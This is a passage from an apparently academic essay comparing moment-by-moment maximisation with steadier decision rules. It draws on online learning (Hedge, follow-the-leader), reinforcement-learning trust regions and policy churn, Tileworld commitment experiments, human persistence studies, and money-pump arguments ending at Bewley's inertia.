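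A cost proportional to the distance moved gives a different result. If a full switch costs 1 and half a switch costs 0.5, the agent stays put when p is between 0.45 and 0.55, just as it does with a fixed switching cost of 1. Outside that band it moves all its effort. Attouch and Soubeyran compare a proportional cost to dry friction, which holds an object still until something pushes it hard enough, and a squared cost to viscous friction, which slows movement without preventing it. A third possibility is a cap on how much effort the agent may shift in one period. The table shows how much of its effort each agent moves to A in the first period if it starts with everything in B.

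| Rule | p = 0.501 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.56 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost of moving | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Proportional cost, 1 for a full switch | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Squared cost, 1 for a full switch (λ = 2) | 1% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Cap of 10% per period | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Only the squared cost removes the jump. An agent with a cap still reverses direction at p = 1/2, although each step is small, and it is just as slow when the case for switching is strong. At p = 0.9 it loses 36 units of expected utility over ten periods compared with an agent that switches immediately. The squared cost stops helping if effort is indivisible, because the agent must then switch fully or not at all, and it behaves exactly as it would with a proportional cost.

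Even when change has a real squared cost, the gradual agent's rule is not necessarily the best response. At p = 0.51 the agent loses 0.9 by leaving some effort in B for nine periods and another 0.1 through its ten small moves. The total is 1, the same as it would lose by switching at once. A maximiser that looked ahead, and expected p to stay the same, would lose only 0.5 by shifting 40% of its effort, then 30%, 20% and 10%. A defender of maximisation can therefore accept gradual change where abrupt change is costly, and can improve on the simple rule.

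If shifting effort between projects has no downside, the gradual agent gives up 0.9 and, by its own estimate, gains nothing. It might still actually do better if its credences are unreliable. Between the extremes, its division of effort depends on the running total of the differences it has seen between the projects, so a brief fluctuation has little effect. Someone who trusts the agent's latest credence will see no benefit in this, since that credence should already reflect all the evidence.

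### Following the leader

Online learning, a branch of computer science, gives a reason not to rely entirely on the latest estimate. It studies agents that choose repeatedly and find out after each round how much every option lost. An agent's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single option. "Follow the leader" means always taking the option with the smallest total loss so far. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) shows how badly this strategy can perform with two options whose first-round losses are 0.5 and 0.

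| Round | Total losses before the round | Leader | Losses in the round | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0 | second | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | first | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 and 1 | second | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 and 2 | first | 1 and 0 | 1 |

If the losses keep alternating for 100 rounds, an agent that follows the leader loses 100. If it had stuck with either option throughout, it would have lost only 50, apart from the opening loss.

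This agent is a moment-by-moment maximiser if it believes that an option's average loss so far is the best forecast of its next loss. By the hundredth round the two options' average losses differ by only about 0.005, yet the agent still switches options every round and loses 1 each time. The earlier bound on what a maximiser can lose at a near-tie does not limit this agent's losses, because its forecasts are wrong.

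The Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, responds to the same record more cautiously. It gives option k a weight of

wₖ = e^(−ηLₖ) / Σ e^(−ηLⱼ)

where Lₖ is the option's total loss so far. The agent can treat the weights as shares of its effort or as probabilities. The learning rate η determines how strongly it responds to differences in the record. As η grows without limit, Hedge turns into following the leader.

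With K options, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1, Hedge's regret is at most ln K/η + ηT/8. The first term is large when the agent learns too slowly, and the second when it reacts too strongly. Choosing η = √(8 ln K/T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of √(T ln K/2). For two options and 100 rounds, η is about 0.24 and the bound is about 6. In the alternating example, the agent's weights move between 47% and 53%, and its total loss after the opening round is about 53.

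The bound on average regret per round shrinks as the number of rounds grows. After 10,000 rounds, total regret is at most about 59, or 0.006 per round. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) stresses that such a bound holds for every sequence of bounded losses, with no other assumption, and that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly in the worst case.

Caution increases the agent's loss when the leading option really is better. De Rooij and colleagues change the example slightly, so that the losses are 1 and 0 in both the opening round and the next one before they start to alternate. The second option then never loses its lead. The table gives the agent's total loss over the 100 rounds after the opening one.

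| Learning rate | Lead changes every round | Lead never changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 51 |
| 0.24 | 53 | 53 |
| 1 | 62 | 57 |
| 10 | 99 | 50 |
| Unlimited (follow the leader) | 100 | 50 |

In another of their experiments, one option slowly fell behind and finished 1,000 rounds with a loss of 508 against the other's 492. Following the leader did very well, and Hedge with a learning rate chosen for the worst case did worse. The regret from following the leader is at most the number of times the lead changes, so it stays small if one option soon takes a lasting lead. An agent that does not know whether the lead will keep changing can use de Rooij and colleagues' FlipFlop algorithm, which alternates between following the leader and a cautious form of Hedge. Its regret is at most 5.64 times that of following the leader, plus 4.64, and in the worst case it grows only with the square root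 of the number of rounds.

### Yesterday's policy as the default

Hedge can update its weights without storing the whole record. It multiplies each of yesterday's weights by e^(−ηℓₖ), where ℓₖ is the option's latest loss, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. These new weights are the ones that maximise

−Σ wₖℓₖ − (1/η) Σ wₖ ln(wₖ/vₖ)

where vₖ is yesterday's weight. This is Ortega and Braun's objective with η in place of β, the negative of the latest loss as the utility, and yesterday's policy as the default. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) derives a more general update, exponentiated gradient, from an objective of the same form, and the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) likewise uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the weights move.

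With a fixed, even default, β = 1 and p = 0.51, Ortega and Braun's agent picked A with probability 0.55 every day and kept changing projects. If each day's policy instead becomes the next day's default, the probability rises to 0.60 on the second day, 0.88 on the tenth and 0.99 on the twenty-third, so the agent gradually approaches the maximiser's choice and then keeps to it.

It can also become entrenched. If p stays at 0.51 for 1,000 days and then falls to 0.1, the agent needs another 25 days before it is as likely to choose B as A, although B is now better by 8 units a day. The agent with the squared cost would switch immediately. Hedge's guarantee does not rule out such a delay, because it compares the agent only with choosing the same option every round. If one option is perfect for 100 rounds and the other is perfect for the next 100, Hedge can lose about 100 and still have almost no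 regret, since always choosing either option also loses 100. Switching from the first option to the second after round 100 would have lost nothing.

### Would a better model solve the problem?

A defender of maximisation will say that the alternating example shows the danger of bad forecasts. Anyone who saw the losses alternate for long enough would expect the pattern to continue, choose the option not due to lose each round, and lose nothing. Suppose the agent initially gives the alternating pattern a probability of 1/1000 and otherwise thinks a fair coin decides which option loses. Each round that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour, so after ten rounds the agent's credence in it is about 1/2. Hedge goes on losing about half a unit a round.

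This reply is right about the example, but it assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the right pattern. An embedded agent cannot count on that, because it is smaller than its world. The difficulty is greatest when the world contains something that predicts the agent. Suppose an opponent can foresee which of two options the agent will take, and makes that option lose 1 and the other lose 0. An agent that puts everything on one predictable option each round loses 100 in 100 rounds, while the better fixed option loses at most 50. A maximiser could see the advantage of randomising only if it knew about the opponent. Hedge's bound on expected loss holds without that knowledge, provided that the opponent cannot foresee each random draw.

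The agent can also use a model while keeping some protection against its failure, because the options in Hedge can be whole strategies, such as "start with the first option and alternate". With two fixed options and two alternating strategies, the bound for 100 rounds is about 8. One of the alternating strategies loses nothing after the opening round, so Hedge will lose at most a little more than 8. The bound grows slowly as strategies are added, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. De Rooij and colleagues point out that Bayes's rule is a special case of Hedge, with η = 1 and each hypothesis's loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In that case the cautious agent and the Bayesian assign the same weights, but a maximiser would use them to calculate expected utilities and choose the act with the highest.

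### Small steps in reinforcement learning

Engineers encountered the same jump in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards what to do. A common method estimates the value of each act in each situation and follows a greedy policy, which takes the act with the highest estimate. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) object that an arbitrarily small change in an act's estimated value can change whether the program selects it. They cite earlier work that identified such jumps as a key obstacle to proving that these methods settle on any policy.

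The trouble is worse when a program's choices affect its later estimates. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) gives an example in which going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 2. The program must use one estimate for several situations, so what it learns on one route distorts its estimate of the other. While it goes left, it estimates left at 0 and right at 1, so it switches to the right. It then estimates right at 2 and left at 3, so it switches back. The cycle continues even though there is no noise and the options are not nearly tied.

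*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains such cycles by dividing the possible estimates into regions, each with its own greedy policy. The program oscillates when its estimates keep crossing a boundary, and nothing guarantees that the policies on either side are good. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) describes how programs that occasionally try a random act can also oscillate, or can settle on different policies in different runs, possibly even the worst one. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) distinguishes this oscillation from the rapid policy changes that its experiments measured in trained networks.

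Sutton and colleagues instead adjust the policy directly. The probability of each act depends smoothly on some parameters, so a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the policy. The program repeatedly moves the parameters a short way in the direction that most improves its expected reward. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate and some technical conditions hold, the process converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment would noticeably improve.

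In the two-project example, let the probability of choosing A be P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the parameter. The gradient of expected utility is then (20p − 10)P(1 − P). At p = 0.51 and P = 0.5 the gradient is 0.05, so a step of that length raises the probability of A to only 0.51. Small steps prevent sudden reversals, but they can also make a habit very slow to change, because the gradient shrinks as P approaches 0 or 1. An agent that starts with a 99% probability of choosing B would need about 540 updates at p = 0.51 before it was as likely to choose A as B.

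### Capping each change of policy

Later methods limit the change in the policy itself, because a program's evidence comes mostly from situations that its old policy led it into. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard bound that makes this precise:

true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2ξγD²/(1 − γ)²

Here D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any situation, ξ is the largest difference between any act's value and the old policy's average, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. If ξ is 1, γ is 0.9 and the estimated improvement is 9D, the bound is 9D − 180D². A change of D = 0.025 then guarantees an improvement of at least 0.11, but when D is above 0.05 the bound is negative, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. Here the agent has reason to change slowly even if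 change carries no penalty, because it knows less about policies further from its own.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) applies this idea by maximising the estimated improvement under a limit on the divergence between the old and new policies. Its successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs less computation. It compares the new and old probabilities of each act the program took, and once their ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, the program gains nothing by moving it further out. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes that this does not strictly limit the ratio or the divergence. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the ratio as a noisy, single-sample estimate of how much the policy has changed.

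Qi and colleagues show how the test can be misleading in language models, which choose one word or word fragment at a time. If a word's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO blocks any further rise, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. But PPO allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 19% of the probability, because the ratio is about 0.81.

Qi and colleagues also trained a small language model on 1,460 mathematics problems, all of which it could already solve. Without a cap on policy change, its performance eventually collapsed, even with very small steps. With a cap on the divergence, it came close to solving every problem. Training also became stable when they blocked only the updates that followed a poor answer and had cut a word's probability by at least 0.5, which were no more than 0.5% of all updates.

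The cap worked only if it measured change from the policy that had produced the data. Measuring from a recalculated version of that policy, which differed slightly because different software computed it, led to collapse again. These experiments are good evidence for limiting change in a learner whose errors can build up, but they do not show that an agent with sound credences should hesitate when two options are nearly tied.

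PPO's clipping removes the incentive for the policy to move further past a limit, but doesn't pull it back. One newer method replaces clipping with a squared penalty on the probability ratio. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* explains that the new objective is highest exactly where PPO would clip, and that it also pulls the policy back if it has moved too far.

### Instability caused by adaptation

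Limiting how fast each agent changes its behaviour may not be enough when several agents adapt to one another. Suppose many commuters use Hedge with learning rate η to choose between two identical roads, and the delay on each road is c times its share of the traffic. If ηc is 3, the traffic settles at an even split. If the delays double, so that ηc is 6, about 93% of the traffic takes one road one day and the other road the next. The average delay is then 0.87c, compared with 0.5c at an even split. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) discusses proofs that such learners can fall into cycles or chaos when the learning rate or, equivalently, the delays are large. A lower learning rate would help, but a commuter cannot tell how low it needs to be without knowing how the others will respond.

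Preferences can have a similar effect. In *On Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, Day shows that when consumers' tastes depend on what they have consumed, changing tastes and changing prices can destabilise each other even if each would settle down alone. Suppose two groups each own one unit of a different good, and each group spends half its income on each good. A dealer changes the price by three times the excess demand. If the price is 1% too high, it will next be about 0.5% too low, then 0.25% too high, and so on until it settles. Now suppose each group gradually loses its taste for its own good, until it buys only the other group's. Demand is then more sensitive to the price, so an error of 1% leads to an error of 2% in the other direction, and then 4%. The market has become unstable even though tastes changed slowly and the dealer's rule stayed the same.

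Even a single consumer who faces fixed prices and always chooses what she likes best can behave erratically. In another of Day's models, consuming a good increases her taste for it up to a point, then reduces it. If z is the share of her income that she spends on the good, next period's share is rz(1 − z), where r grows with the square of her income. At r = 1.5, her spending settles at a third of her income. If her income rises by half, r becomes about 3.4, and her spending alternates between 46% and 84% of her income. When r is above about 3.57, the share can fluctuate without ever repeating.

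Day does not regard all such changes as mistakes. Someone may enjoy skiing more after a beach holiday and the beach more after skiing. A maximiser who foresaw this would plan to alternate, and a penalty on change would make her holidays worse. But in the erratic case she would have to work out how each choice will affect her tastes many periods ahead. Day argues that nobody with limited memory and imperfect accuracy can do this, even in principle. He expects people to plan strategically only in a narrow range of important matters, and otherwise to make cautious, approximate choices that take account of only part of their situation.

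## What experiments show about switching and steadiness

Day expects people to choose cautiously, and the argument against moment-by-moment maximisation also depends on claims about how real agents behave. Its supporters say that an agent does worse over time if it switches every time its ranking of the options reverses. Several of the rival models assume that real agents don't switch sharply when one option overtakes another. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly with computer programs in very simple worlds.

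### Commitment in the Tileworld

The filter and override that Bratman and colleagues designed should be most useful in a world that changes while the agent is thinking. Martha Pollack, one of the designers, helped build a simulated world to test this. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a robot that pushes tiles around a grid and scores points by filling holes with them. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear at a rate the researcher sets. These changes continue while the robot deliberates, so a hole may vanish before the robot has decided whether to fill it.

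Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare "bold" robots, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. The better policy depended on how fast the world changed. A bold robot spends less time deliberating, but it is slower to detect that the hole it is heading for has disappeared.

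Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a richer version of the test. The original robot had only one kind of goal and earned the same points however it filled a hole, so it had little to deliberate about. The new robot also had to refuel and build stockpiles of tiles, and it earned more points if a tile's shape matched the hole. It could carry several tiles at once instead of pushing one, but carrying more used more fuel.

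Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. She ran each combination 51 times, for a total of nearly 8,000 runs, and each run lasted 80,000 clock ticks (the robot can move one square per tick). The least committed robot interrupted its work to weigh up every change it noticed. The most committed robot seldom reconsidered anything until it had finished its current plan, and it scored higher on average at every rate of change. The table shows how clearly the two robots' scores differed at some of those rates, using the t statistic (the difference between their average scores divided by the standard error of that difference).

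| Rate of change | t statistic | Significance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | p < 0.15 |
| 5 | 3.1 | p < 0.0025 |
| 10 | 5.7 | p < 0.0005 |
| 20 | 7.0 | p < 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.2 | p < 0.0005 |
| 60 | 0.7 | p < 0.25 |

The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, reached a peak, and then shrank. Pollack's explanation is that in a slow world the robot meets few new options and has plenty of time to think about them, so a filter saves little. In a faster world the robot has more options and less time, so the filter saves more. But a faster world also leaves more tasks unfinished, which makes it more important not to pass over a good one. At the highest rate both robots did so badly that their scores hardly differed. Pollack also found that beyond a certain point, making a robot more committed did not improve its score further.

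These results support Bratman's claim that an agent can do better overall by keeping to its plans, even though some of its individual acts are worse than the alternatives. They also support theories that count deliberation time against an agent, because the cautious robot's problem is that it spends too much time thinking. They provide less support for the argument from instability, because Pollack didn't measure how often the robots changed course at a near-tie or what they lost by it. A robot that could compare its options instantly would lose nothing by comparing them at every tick. A defender of maximisation will add that a robot that valued its own time correctly would have chosen to deliberate less. Pollack deliberately made the Tileworld artificial to control how fast it changes and how long thinking takes, so the experiments show that commitment can be useful but not how often it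 is useful elsewhere.

### Maximisers that stop learning

A maximiser can also do badly because its choices determine what it finds out. In *Rationality in context*, Klein, Marx and Scheller (2018) simulated agents that meet in pairs and bargain over a surplus worth 4 per round. Each agent demands either 3 or 1. If both demand 3, neither gets anything and they try again. Once either agent demands 1, they keep the resulting division until the match ends, after 10 to 20 rounds. If both demand 1 in the same round, they get 2 each. An agent decides only how many rounds to hold out before it gives in, which is called its toughness.

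An agent that outlasts its opponent learns exactly how tough the opponent was, while one that gives in first learns only that the opponent was tougher. After each match, the agent updates its credences by giving 90% weight to its old ones and 10% to the evidence from that match.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a match lasts ten rounds, and an agent thinks every opponent either gives in after three rounds or never gives in. If the agent gives in at once, it gets 1 in each round, or 10 in all. If it holds out for four rounds, it gets 3 × 7 = 21 from an opponent that gives in and 1 × 6 = 6 from one that never does. If q is the agent's credence that the opponent will never give in, holding out has an expected utility of 21 − 15q, which is more than 10 if q is below 11/15 (about 0.733).

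At q = 0.73 the agent holds out for four rounds, and at q = 0.74 it gives in at once. Klein and colleagues point out that even small variations in an agent's beliefs may greatly change its best toughness. An agent that gives in at once also can't correct its belief, because it sees the same thing whichever kind of opponent it meets, so q stays at 0.74 however many matches it plays. If half of its opponents would in fact give in after three rounds, holding out would be worth 13.5, and the agent loses 3.5 in every match.

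In the main simulation, 100 agents of five types bargained for 1,000 rounds, and Klein and colleagues ran each combination of settings 100 times. One type always chose the toughness with the highest expected utility. Another, the "Experimenter", did the same in 90% of its matches and never gave in during the other 10%. A third type always gave in immediately, and a fourth never gave in. The fifth raised its toughness by one round after each win and lowered it by one round after each loss.

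The Experimenter earned more than the maximiser in every setting that Klein and colleagues tried. Agents that never gave in often earned more than the maximiser too, although their success depended more on who else was in the population. To test whether the Experimenter gained simply by being tough now and then, Klein and colleagues added a type that acted by the same rule but ignored everything it learned in its tough matches. This type earned significantly less than the Experimenter, so the information mattered. The results were similar when the agents played 1,000 rounds first and only their earnings in the next 1,000 counted, so the maximiser's uninformed starting beliefs don't explain why it earned less.

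Klein and colleagues conclude that a theory of rationality should include standards for gathering evidence as well as for choosing acts. A defender of maximisation can reply that their maximiser is short-sighted. It considers only the present match, although holding out now could improve its choices in many later ones. A maximiser that looked ahead would count the value of what it learns by holding out, and might well experiment too. But it would have to calculate how much experimenting is worthwhile, which the Experimenter's fixed rule avoids.

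The simulation does not support inertia. In the example, the agent that always gives in is perfectly steady, and its steadiness keeps it ignorant. The Experimenter does better because it regularly departs from what it currently thinks best. Models that penalise an agent for leaving its default, or limit how fast it may change, could make this problem worse unless the default includes some experiments.

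In a second simulation, Klein and colleagues charged every agent a cost of living each round and removed those that ran out of money. When this cost was between about 0.3 and 1.1 units, agents that always gave in were the most likely to survive. They earned the least on average, but their income was certain. Once the cost rose above 1.2, that income no longer covered it, and their share of the population fell abruptly. Which agent does better over time can therefore depend on whether one measures average income or chance of survival.

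### How often a learning program changes its mind

Until 2022, few engineers knew how often the programs they trained reversed their choices. The experiments in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* measured this in programs that learn to play Atari video games. Such a program follows a greedy policy, choosing the move its neural network rates highest. It learns by repeatedly adjusting the network, each time using a small sample of past play.

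In a typical run, a single adjustment changed the greedy move in about 10% of situations. The researchers asked more than 50 specialists, including three inventors of the method, how many adjustments a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Since a program of this kind makes about ten million adjustments during training, its greedy move in an average situation changes about a million times. In Pong, each adjustment still changed about 5% of the greedy moves after the program's play had stopped improving.

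Near-ties between moves explain part of the churn. Churn fell substantially when the researchers used a training method that widens the gap between the best move and the rest by lowering the estimates of the others. Most of the changes were not swaps between moves with the same effect, such as two buttons that do the same thing. Near-ties allow errors in the estimates to change which move ranks best, but they don't cause the errors. Churn fell dramatically when the researchers replaced the deep network with a linear one. They think the most likely cause is a combination of noisy adjustments and a network in which learning about one situation alters the estimates for all the others.

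This is good evidence for one premise of the instability argument, that some real learners face many choices in which a tiny change in their estimates reverses the best act, and that their estimates never stop changing. It is weaker evidence that the reversals do harm, because the programs played very well. Several moves often lead to equally good results, so a program can keep changing its policy without playing any worse. Defenders of maximisation would expect this, since reversals at a near-tie should make little difference to expected utility.

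The researchers suggest that churn may even be useful, because a program whose preferred moves keep changing tries more things. Engineers usually make such programs explore by adding random moves. To separate the two sources of variety, the researchers trained programs with and without random moves (1% of all moves, when included). They also varied whether the program acted on the latest version of its network or on an older copy, replaced only once every 120,000 frames of play. Acting on the older copy removes most of the churn from the program's behaviour.

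| Network the program acts on | Random moves | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 1% | The usual standard |
| Latest version | None after the start of training | Often about as good |
| Older copy | 1% | Sometimes worse |
| Older copy | None after the start of training | Collapsed in most games |

Churn can therefore replace deliberate exploration. The researchers add that it may explore more coherently than random moves do, since the program follows each version of its policy for a little while, whereas its next greedy move often undoes a random one. But the programs churn far more than exploration requires. In a further test, replacing the acting copy only about once every 1,000 adjustments preserved most of the benefit.

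Tang and Berseth (2024) looked instead for harm caused by churn. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, they argue that churn can compound. An adjustment meant for one situation also changes the program's estimates and choices in others, and these unintended changes distort the next adjustment. The problem also affects PPO, which is supposed to keep each policy change small. PPO checks only the situations in its current sample, so its policy can move well beyond the limit in others.

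Their remedy takes only a few lines of code. Each time the program adjusts the network, it draws a second sample of situations, separate from the one it is learning from, and incurs a penalty if its outputs there differ from those of the previous version. The program can still change in response to the sample it is learning from, but the penalty discourages changes elsewhere, for which that sample gives no direct evidence.

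The method reduced churn and usually improved performance. Some of the largest gains came when Tang and Berseth trained PPO to control simulated walking bodies, using networks four times as wide as usual. The scores below are averages over six runs of ten million steps.

| Simulated body | PPO | PPO with the penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,014 | 4,917 | 63% |
| Humanoid | 2,998 | 4,831 | 61% |
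| Two-legged walker | 3,795 | 4,668 | 23% |

The effect was less consistent elsewhere. In six maze tasks that a program had to learn from a fixed set of recorded data, penalising changes in the policy raised the average score in five and lowered it in one. With two other algorithms, penalising policy changes often helped, while penalising changes in the value estimates helped only slightly. Tang and Berseth also think their method helps networks stay able to learn, so steadier behaviour may not explain all of the improvement.

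These findings are compatible with churn helping exploration, since a program may benefit from trying varied actions and still perform worse when every adjustment changes its choices in unrelated situations. Tang and Berseth's results, like Qi and colleagues' experiments, support limiting change in a learner whose estimates shift for no good reason, but not in an agent that has weighed its evidence correctly.

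### Human choice near indifference

People don't switch as sharply as the formula implies either. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee asked students and members of the National Guard to decide repeatedly whether to stake five cents on a game of poker dice. A strict maximiser with fixed beliefs and desires would refuse the bet whenever the prize was below some amount and accept it whenever the prize was above that amount. The players instead accepted more often as the prize rose, and over a range of prizes they accepted the same bet on some occasions and refused it on others. Mosteller and Nogee treated the prize at which a player accepted half the time as his point of indifference.

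Ortega and Braun's exponential rule predicts this pattern, which also fits MacIver's suggestion that agents choose partly at random when their options are close. But a maximiser whose beliefs fluctuate would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent in the two-project example always picks the project with the higher expected utility, but its credence varies from day to day around p with a standard deviation of 0.08. The table compares how often this agent picks A with the exponential rule's predictions for β = 1 and an even default.

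| Average credence in s | Maximiser with fluctuating credence | Ortega and Braun's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.56 | 77% | 77% |
| 0.60 | 89% | 88% |

Telling these agents apart by how often they pick A would take an enormous number of choices. Graded choice is therefore good evidence against a maximiser with perfectly stable credences and utilities, but it doesn't show that people lack a threshold or that choosing this way is sensible. The players' choices may have varied because they were inattentive, or bored after so many similar bets.

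In a 2009 perception experiment, Arbora Resulaj and colleagues asked people to report which way a cloud of dots was moving by pushing a handle towards one of two targets. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move, but people still occasionally changed direction on the way, and these changes corrected more mistakes than they caused. The researchers proposed that the brain was still processing the last of what the eyes had seen. In their model, the hand changes course only if this late evidence reaches a second threshold.

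Like the maximiser with a switching cost, the model stays on its present course until the evidence passes a margin. The reversals were abrupt, and most were useful. Someone who never changed direction would have made more errors, so too much steadiness can lead to mistakes. But these decisions last about a second, and people who change their minds about a career have much more to lose than a little time and effort.

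### Keeping to a destination

The most direct comparison between people and a maximiser comes from a simple computer game. In *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues had people steer a marker across a 15 × 15 grid to either of two destinations equally far from the start. They told players to arrive in as few steps as possible. Players knew that each step had a 10% chance of sending the marker to a neighbouring square instead of the one they chose.

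The drifts were random in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, without telling the players, the program waited for the first move that brought the marker closer to one destination and further from the other, then pushed the marker one square in the opposite direction. The destinations had been equally far away before that move, but now the one the player had just chosen was two steps further than the other. The player had nothing to gain in the game by keeping to the original choice.

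Cheng and colleagues compared the players with a model that calculates the expected value of every move, then picks one using the same kind of exponential rule as Ortega and Braun's agent. Unlike many of the players, the model always went to the nearer destination.

| Who was playing | Number of people | Kept to the original destination |
|---|---|---|
| Model | – | 0% |
| Alone | 50 | 70% |
| Alone, with a 2-second pause after each drift | 20 | 30% |
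| Alone, with a 5-second pause after each drift | 20 | 30% |
| With an observer in the room | 50 | 86% |
| Alongside another player | 50 | 88% |

The model's choices are slightly random, but it shows no persistence. Making an agent's choice probabilities vary smoothly with its beliefs is therefore not enough to reproduce what people do. The agent would also need something that favours its current goal, such as an intention, a penalty for switching, or a default of carrying on.

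The pauses suggest that much of the persistence comes from lack of time to think. This fits Bratman's view that plans save people from deliberating again. Another, less interesting explanation is that people playing quickly may have pressed the same key again before they noticed the drift. One such press would return the marker to the square equally far from both destinations, where the original choice was as good as the other. A pause would prevent this, whether or not the player used it to reconsider.

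Neither explanation covers the 30% who kept to their destination after a pause. Lengthening the pause from two seconds to five made no difference, so more time to think might not have changed their minds. But that was only six of 20 people, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The players also had little reason to care about two extra steps, since they received course credit or a small payment for taking part. A defender of maximisation could say that for some of them, the slight effort of choosing again outweighed the steps saved.

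The effect of company is harder to explain in that way. People persisted more often when they believed that someone else was playing (88% against 70%, p = 0.027). An observer in the room made a similar difference, but it fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.054). Cheng and colleagues suggest that people keep to their goals partly so that others can predict them. Bratman gave this as one reason for having plans, but being predictable had no practical use in this game, because the other player was in fact a computer program and the two markers could enter the same square or go to the same destination without getting in each other's way.

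If Cheng and colleagues are right, the players brought a habit from ordinary life, where being predictable is valuable, into a game where it only added steps. Bratman's theory can accommodate this, because it judges a habit by its long-run results. A critic can argue that steadiness made these players do worse by their own stated goal. Deciding between these views would require knowing how much the habit benefits people elsewhere, which a single critical round of a computer game can't measure.

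## Can a steady agent be exploited, and is it a maximiser after all?

The players who kept to the more distant destination lost two steps, and nobody gained by it. If steadiness also let other people take an agent's money, the case for maximisation would be stronger. Philosophers test for this with money pumps, in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face (Gustafsson 2022, *Money-Pump Arguments*).

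### Trading in a circle

The standard case is a Dutch book against circular preferences, which Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates with pizza. A man prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. He starts with a slice of mushroom pizza and makes three trades:

1. He pays a penny to swap the mushroom slice for pineapple.
2. He swaps the pineapple slice for onion at no charge.
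3. He swaps the onion slice for mushroom at no charge.

He now has the slice he started with and a penny less. His strategy was dominated, meaning that another available strategy, refusing every trade, was better in some respect he cared about and worse in none.

MacIver points out that a trader exploits an agent's decisions, not its preferences, so whether a steady agent can be exploited depends on the rule it follows. An agent that switches only for a gain above some margin is safe from circular trades as long as its beliefs and desires stay the same. Every trade it accepts raises its expected utility, so no series of trades can bring it back to where it began.

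A short-sighted maximiser with unsteady beliefs can more easily be led through trades that leave it where it started, but worse off. Suppose the two projects yield their utility only once, at the end, and a broker takes 0.1 units of utility for each change of project. Whenever the agent's credence in s moves from 0.51 to 0.49 or back, the agent switches projects, giving up 0.1 units for an expected gain of 0.2. After 20 reversals it is back on its original project and has lost 2 units. This isn't strictly a money pump, because the agent's beliefs changed between trades. A maximiser that foresaw the fluctuations would have waited.

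Inertia also lets someone exploit the agent by charging it to stay where it is. Suppose an agent committed to A reconsiders only if B is better by more than 2, and p is 1/2. A supplier demands 1.9 units to let work on A continue. This leaves A worth 3.1 and B worth 5. B is better by only 1.9, so the agent pays without reconsidering. If the supplier makes the same demand twice more, the agent will have lost 5.7 units on a project worth 5, although it could have moved to B for nothing. An agent that kept a running total would have reconsidered at the second demand. A short-sighted maximiser would be just as vulnerable if moving to B really lost it 2 units.

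Randomised choice is the easiest to exploit if the agent treats each offer separately. Let p be 1/2 again, and suppose someone keeps offering to swap the agent's project for the other one at a charge of 0.1. With β = 1 and an even default, Ortega and Braun's rule accepts each offer with probability 0.475. Over 100 offers the agent loses about 4.8 units, nearly as much as either project is worth. If its default is to decline with probability 0.99, it loses only about 0.09. MacIver notes that for agents that choose partly at random, a set of limits on sums around cycles of options replaces transitivity as the relevant condition.

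### Bewley's inertia

Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002) builds inertia into a theory of choice for agents with imprecise credences. It starts from Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, and uncertainty, where it does not. Bewley drops completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two options. The other standard assumptions then give the agent a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent prefers x to y only if x has the higher expected utility on every distribution in the set.

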